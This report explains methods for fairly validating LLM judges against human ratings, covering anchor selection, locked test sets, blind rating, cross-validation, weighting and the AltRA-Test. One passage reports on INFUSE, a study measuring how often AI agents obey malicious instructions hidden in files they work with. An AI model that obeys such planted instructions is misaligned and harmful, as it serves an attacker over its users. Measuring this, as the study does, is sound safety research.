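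Some newer datasets keep the items that a model gets right. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) kept only physics problems that GPT-5 could solve. GPT-5 had to solve the easier problems in one attempt and the hard ones in at least one of three. The paper warns that this probably favours models from GPT-5's family and advises against using the problems as a benchmark. The filter does less harm when the dataset is used as intended, to train smaller models from other families.

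*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, tried to measure whether models have an advantage on questions they helped select. It kept harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused to answer. Models from the five families scored higher on average than three models from outside them. The study attributes the difference mainly to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. That is plausible, but a comparison with only three outside models can't separate a family's real strength from the benefit of having helped choose the questions.

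*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) provides the clearest result against a large bias. It used LLMs to build a test of secure programming, then built 40 more scenarios with an entirely different set of models. The two versions ranked models almost identically, with a correlation above 0.9, and neither set of builders had a systematic advantage on its own scenarios over models that had built neither version. This shows that helping to make a test doesn't necessarily favour a model. It is weaker evidence about anchors selected by agreement, because building a scenario is different from keeping an item only if the judge's own score for it matches the human score.

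## Procedures that keep selection apart from testing

Drawing the test items at random before selecting any anchors is the most reliable way to measure a judge fairly. Other precautions keep the human scores independent of the judge. When human ratings are scarce, repeated splits can replace a separate test set.

### A locked test set

A program picks the test items at random, and the people who choose the anchors don't look at the scores for those items. They also have to decide in advance anything they might otherwise adjust to fit the test results. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines corrections to LLM judges across eight subject areas, fixed the items, answers and judge prompts before fitting any correction. It later ran five more judges on the same items.

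Suppose an evaluator has 400 answers on a five-point scale, and several people have scored each one without seeing the judge's scores. A sound protocol has four steps:

1. Draw 200 answers at random and lock them away as the test set.
2. From the other 200, choose 32 anchors on which people agree closely, with six or seven at each score level. They form a bank of examples for the judge's prompt.
3. Run the judge with these examples on the remaining 168 answers, and use the results to settle the prompt's wording and fit the score map.
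4. Fix the prompt and the map, run the judge once on the test set, and report the result.

If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 point across answers, the mean gap on the 200 test answers has a standard error of 1/√200 ≈ 0.07 points. The table shows how much less precise the estimate is with a smaller test set.

| Test answers | Left for selection | Standard error of the mean gap | 95% margin | 95% margin for a type that makes up 20% of answers |
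|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.07 | ±0.14 | ±0.31 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.10 | ±0.20 | ±0.44 |
| 50 | 350 | 0.14 | ±0.28 | ±0.62 |

Halving the test set widens every margin of error by 41%. A measured gap of 0.17 points is distinguishable from zero with 200 test answers but not with 100. The loss of precision matters most when estimating the judge's error on a particular kind of answer. If a fifth of the answers are long and the judge overrates them by 0.4 points, that bias could easily go undetected in the smaller test set.

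In return, the evaluator gets 100 more candidate anchors, which helps little unless some score level is rare. If 3% of answers have a human score of 5, a pool of 200 contains about six of them and a pool of 300 about nine. It is usually better to collect ratings for extra answers that look likely to get a 5 and add them to the selection pool, which leaves the test set intact. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for panels of judges, where fitting a correction and validating it draw on the same limited labels.

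A random split can still leak information if the pool contains near-copies. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models that operate metro ticket machines. Hendriks set aside 238 of 955 cases before training any model, but some of them share templates with the training cases. Of the 149 held-out cases with a defined origin and destination, 90 have the same pair as at least one training case. An evaluator choosing anchors can avoid this by putting all answers to the same question on the same side of the split, although the test set then contains fewer independent items than its size suggests.

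Even when a test set is kept separate from selection, its human scores may not measure the right quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scorers insensitive to the quality in question reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge measures that quality.

### Human scores that the judge hasn't influenced

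To prevent the rubber-stamp effect, raters should score each answer without seeing the judge's score or knowing which system wrote it. The drawback is that they don't see suggestions that might have helped them notice something. Three studies from 2026 show how much the details matter.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in files and other material they work with. LLM judges read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had complied. To check the judges, three annotators labelled 219 records without seeing any judge's verdict, and a program checked the annotation package for leaked labels. Each record received at least two independent labels, and the annotators agreed well (kappa 0.85).

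A majority vote of three LLM judges from different companies had a kappa of 0.92 with the consensus of blind human ratings. GPT-4o-mini, which had judged all the runs for the main results, reached only 0.53 and missed 24 of the 60 cases that people labelled as compliance. The annotators' instructions matched the judges' rubric, so comparing their labels couldn't reveal a flaw in the definition of compliance.

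*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade answers to legal questions from 1 to 5. Two annotators with legal training scored 120 of the answers through an interface that hid the judge's score and the system's name. The researchers had decided in advance to require a correlation of at least 0.80 and a weighted kappa of at least 0.60, which kept them from lowering the standard to fit the result. Both were about 0.85.

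Both annotators gave a 5 to all nine answers that Claude had given a 4. This disagreement didn't affect the study's accuracy figures, which count both scores as correct, but a filter for exact agreement would have removed all nine answers. Claude had also given 99 of the 120 answers either a 1 or a 5, and a high correlation is easier to reach when scores cluster at the ends of the scale. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators were project collaborators and may have shared expectations.

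Hendriks compared automated scores, most of them from Claude Haiku 4.5, with two people's ratings of 100 cases on a scale from 0 to 2. Hendriks rated first and saw each automated score only after locking the rating. The second rater never saw the automated scores.

| Pair | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hendriks and the automated scores | 82% | 0.53 |
| Second rater and the automated scores | 69% | 0.02 |
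| Hendriks and the second rater | 76% | 0.25 |

Locking kept the automated score for each case from influencing that case's rating, but earlier scores could still influence it by showing how the judge tended to score. Hendriks also designed the benchmark and adjusted its rubrics, so a shared understanding of the rules could equally explain the higher agreement, and the study design can't separate the two explanations.

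The second rater and the automated scoring agreed on 69% of cases, barely more than the two thirds or so expected by chance when one gives the top score in 89 cases and the other in 73. Hendriks attributes the resulting kappa of 0.02 to these skewed scores, but Hendriks also gave the top score in 78 cases and still agreed with the automated scoring well above chance. The second rater's scores therefore provide almost no evidence that the automated scoring identifies poor responses. This rater may have been too lenient, having given full credit in two cases that Hendriks and the judge both scored zero.

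Hendriks changed the judge's rubrics three times during development, then stopped to avoid overfitting them to the human-rated cases. Ratings of new cases, collected after the last change, would have given a cleaner test.

Some studies plan a blind check but publish before running it. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that writes school test questions and revises them until an LLM judge approves. The paper names circularity as a limitation and describes a blinded study, prepared but not yet run, in which people will rate 360 questions. The study's analysis is fixed in advance, and it includes extra questions that the judge had failed. Until people have rated the questions, their reported quality depends on the same judge that the system was built to satisfy.

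### Anchors chosen without the judge under test

Choosing anchors only by coverage and the spread of human ratings keeps the judge's scores out of the selection. This method requires several human ratings per item and may select many examples that the judge already scores correctly. A random test set is still necessary, because a judge may be more accurate on items where people agree.

If human ratings are too scarce to rank the candidates, scores from several other judges can help. The evaluator leaves out the judge under test, as in the search for representative conversations. This works only to the extent that the other judges' errors differ from those of the excluded judge. It is safest to leave out closely related models too, since Phang and colleagues found that a filter based on one model also disadvantaged separately trained copies of it.

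The panel's majority vote in *INFUSE* matched people closely on a precisely defined question, which is encouraging. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, panels did much worse on looser qualities such as linguistic acceptability. An evaluator can find out which case applies by having people rate a small random sample. Planting known faults in simulated data, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows when a selection rule would fail, but not whether it has failed on the real items.

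### Repeated splits when ratings are scarce

With only 80 rated answers, reserving 40 for testing would leave few candidates for anchors and a margin of 0.31 points on the mean gap. Nested cross-validation uses every answer in selection and also once as a test item, with anchors chosen without it. The evaluator divides the 80 answers into five groups of 16. For each group in turn, they choose the penalty weights, choose the anchors and fit the score map using only the other 64 answers, then test the result on the 16. To compare penalty weights, they split the 64 again in the same way, which is why the method is called "nested".

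The estimate then uses 80 answers instead of 40, which reduces the standard error from 0.16 to about 0.11. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the five rounds share most of their data. The main drawback is the extra computation. If the anchors go into the prompt and the evaluator compares five penalty weights with four inner groups, the judge has to score answers 1,680 times. One score per answer is enough if the anchors are only used to fit a score map.

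Cross-validation tests the selection procedure, not a particular set of anchors. The evaluator then applies the procedure to all 80 answers to produce the final set, which is itself untested. If the five rounds chose very different anchors, the final set probably depends heavily on chance. The evaluator must also repeat the selection inside every round. Choosing the anchors once from all 80 answers and cross-validating only the score map would be double dipping, because the answers used for testing would also have been used for selection.

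A simpler version repeats a single split many times. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a study of ways to combine the verdicts of many judges, Li (2026) split each dataset into random halves 100 times and used only one half of each split to rank the judges and fit the corrections. Averaging over the splits keeps the result from depending on one lucky split, but it doesn't add data, and the smallest dataset had only 350 comparisons.

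Li's results also show that disagreement can be useful. With a fitted correction, the full panel predicted the right answers better than the five most accurate judges did. On RewardBench 2, the average prediction loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. A consistently wrong judge still provides information once the correction accounts for its errors. The same reasoning applies to fitting a score map, although Li selected judges rather than items.

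### Rejected items and inverse-probability weights

If the evaluator already has human and judge scores for the whole pool, the cheapest safeguard is to report the judge's errors on the rejected items as well as on the anchors. For the lenient judge in the earlier example, weighting the mean gaps of the accepted and rejected answers by their shares of the pool recovers the true figure:

0.24 × 0.08 + 0.76 × 1.29 = 1.00

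*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how content gets into AI-generated answers, likewise recommends reporting patterns of disagreement as well as an overall correlation. Part of the contrast between the groups comes from selection itself. Putting a person in the judge's role, as He and colleagues did in their control, can show how large that part is.

When rating the whole pool is too expensive, the evaluator can rate a sample that favours some items, provided that every item has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Each rated item then counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

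estimated pool mean = (1/N) × Σ y_i / p_i

N is the size of the pool, y_i is the measured value for item i, such as its gap, and p_i is the item's chance of selection. The sum runs over the selected items. An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten items, and one that was certain to be selected counts as one.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, used this approach to check two judges of answers to financial questions. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 gave different verdicts on 252 of 3,000 answers. Without seeing either verdict, one of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 of the 2,748 answers on which the judges agreed. Each labelled answer from the agreed group therefore has a weight of about 11. With this weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the human labels on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%.

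Without weights, DeepSeek's figure would have been about 76%, because disputed answers made up half the sample but only 8% of the pool. Restricting the sample to agreed answers would have given both judges the same figure, about 94%, because they had given the same verdicts. All the evidence about which judge is better comes from the disputed answers. Oversampling them reduced precision only slightly. The weighted figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a simple random sample of 504, which would have contained only about 42 disputed answers.

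Weighting can't correct for a hard cut-off on the human–judge gap, because disputed items then have no chance of selection and their weight, 1/p_i, is undefined. For the lenient judge, any weighted average of the gaps that pass the cut-off lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the true mean gap is 1.

The evaluator can avoid this by giving disputed items a small chance of being selected. In a selection pool of 200 answers, about 48 would pass the filter and 152 would fail. If the evaluator draws 24 of the first group and 8 of the second at random, then weights each answer by the number it represents (2 and 19), the weighted mean gap is correct on average. Its standard error is about 0.26, compared with 0.18 for 32 answers drawn at random from the whole pool, because only eight answers represent the 152 that failed.

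For *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues drew 119 records at random, added 100 on which the three judges disagreed, and recorded the chances of selection. The judges disagreed on only 9.1% of the records they all scored, so the published kappas come from an unusually difficult sample. The researchers note that estimates for all the runs require weights.

A second check in *GANDR* shows how much weights can matter. An LLM tool labelled each claim in a legal answer as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Qian and colleagues drew 37 claims with each label and used the 131 on which both annotators agreed. They report that the tool caught 88% of the problem claims. Their figures imply that it missed problems in 11 of the 35 claims it marked as supported. If the tool marked, hypothetically, 80% of all claims as supported in normal use, those misses would count for much more and the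 share caught would fall to about 39%. This estimate is rough because 35 claims is a small sample. Still, the reported 88% holds for the tool's normal output only if the four labels are about equally common there.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

If each item in the test set has at least three human scores, the evaluator can also check whether the judge could replace one of the raters. Earlier tests of this kind required the same people to rate every item. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet.

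In each round, AltRA-Test draws items at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, and picks three human scores for each. It then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three with the judge's score. Let R_h be Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and R_m the alpha for the mixed panel. After several hundred rounds, the judge passes if

R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

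is positive in at least 95% of them. The last term is the tolerated loss, which lets disagreement (1 − alpha) rise by up to 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel can fall to 0.56. The tolerance is smaller for larger panels, where replacing one score has less effect.

The researchers tested the method on simulated ratings with known correct labels. With 200 items, judges more accurate than the human raters passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time.

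Another simulation gave humans and the judge a shared bias by including one tempting wrong label for each item, which anyone who made an error chose half the time. Less accurate judges still passed only 2% of the time. But the humans and the judge made their errors independently, and even the least accurate raters gave the correct label at least half the time. The simulation therefore doesn't cover the harder case in which most raters and the judge make the same mistake on the same item, such as overrating a padded essay. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that humans and the judge share.

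The tolerance grows as people disagree more, so when human agreement is very low, even a judge that assigns labels at random can pass. Such a judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05, where the human raters were also close to random. The researchers recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

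With one standard prompting method, LLM judges passed the test on real data in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised the total to 95. The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because the test's statistical guarantee assumes that the prompt was chosen independently of the test items. An evaluator should choose the prompt on the selection pool and run the test once on the locked set.

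Running AltRA-Test on anchors chosen for human–judge agreement would be circular, because replacing a human score with the judge's would usually raise agreement on those items, even if the judge is poor on other items.

A judge can also pass with all raters pooled but fail with some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

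### A checklist for readers

These questions help in judging a paper that reports anchors chosen for agreement:

- Did the researchers draw the test items at random before selecting anchors?
- Did the raters work without seeing any of the judge's scores, including those for earlier items?
- How many people rated each anchor, and does the set cover every score level and kind of answer?
- How many items did the filter reject, and how large were the judge's errors on them?
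- Did the judge under test, or a close relative, help choose the items?
- Did the researchers settle the prompt, penalty weights and success threshold before running the test?
- If the sample favours some items, did every item have a known chance of selection above zero, and do the results use weights?
- Does anything besides ratings, such as a check of the facts, support the human scores?
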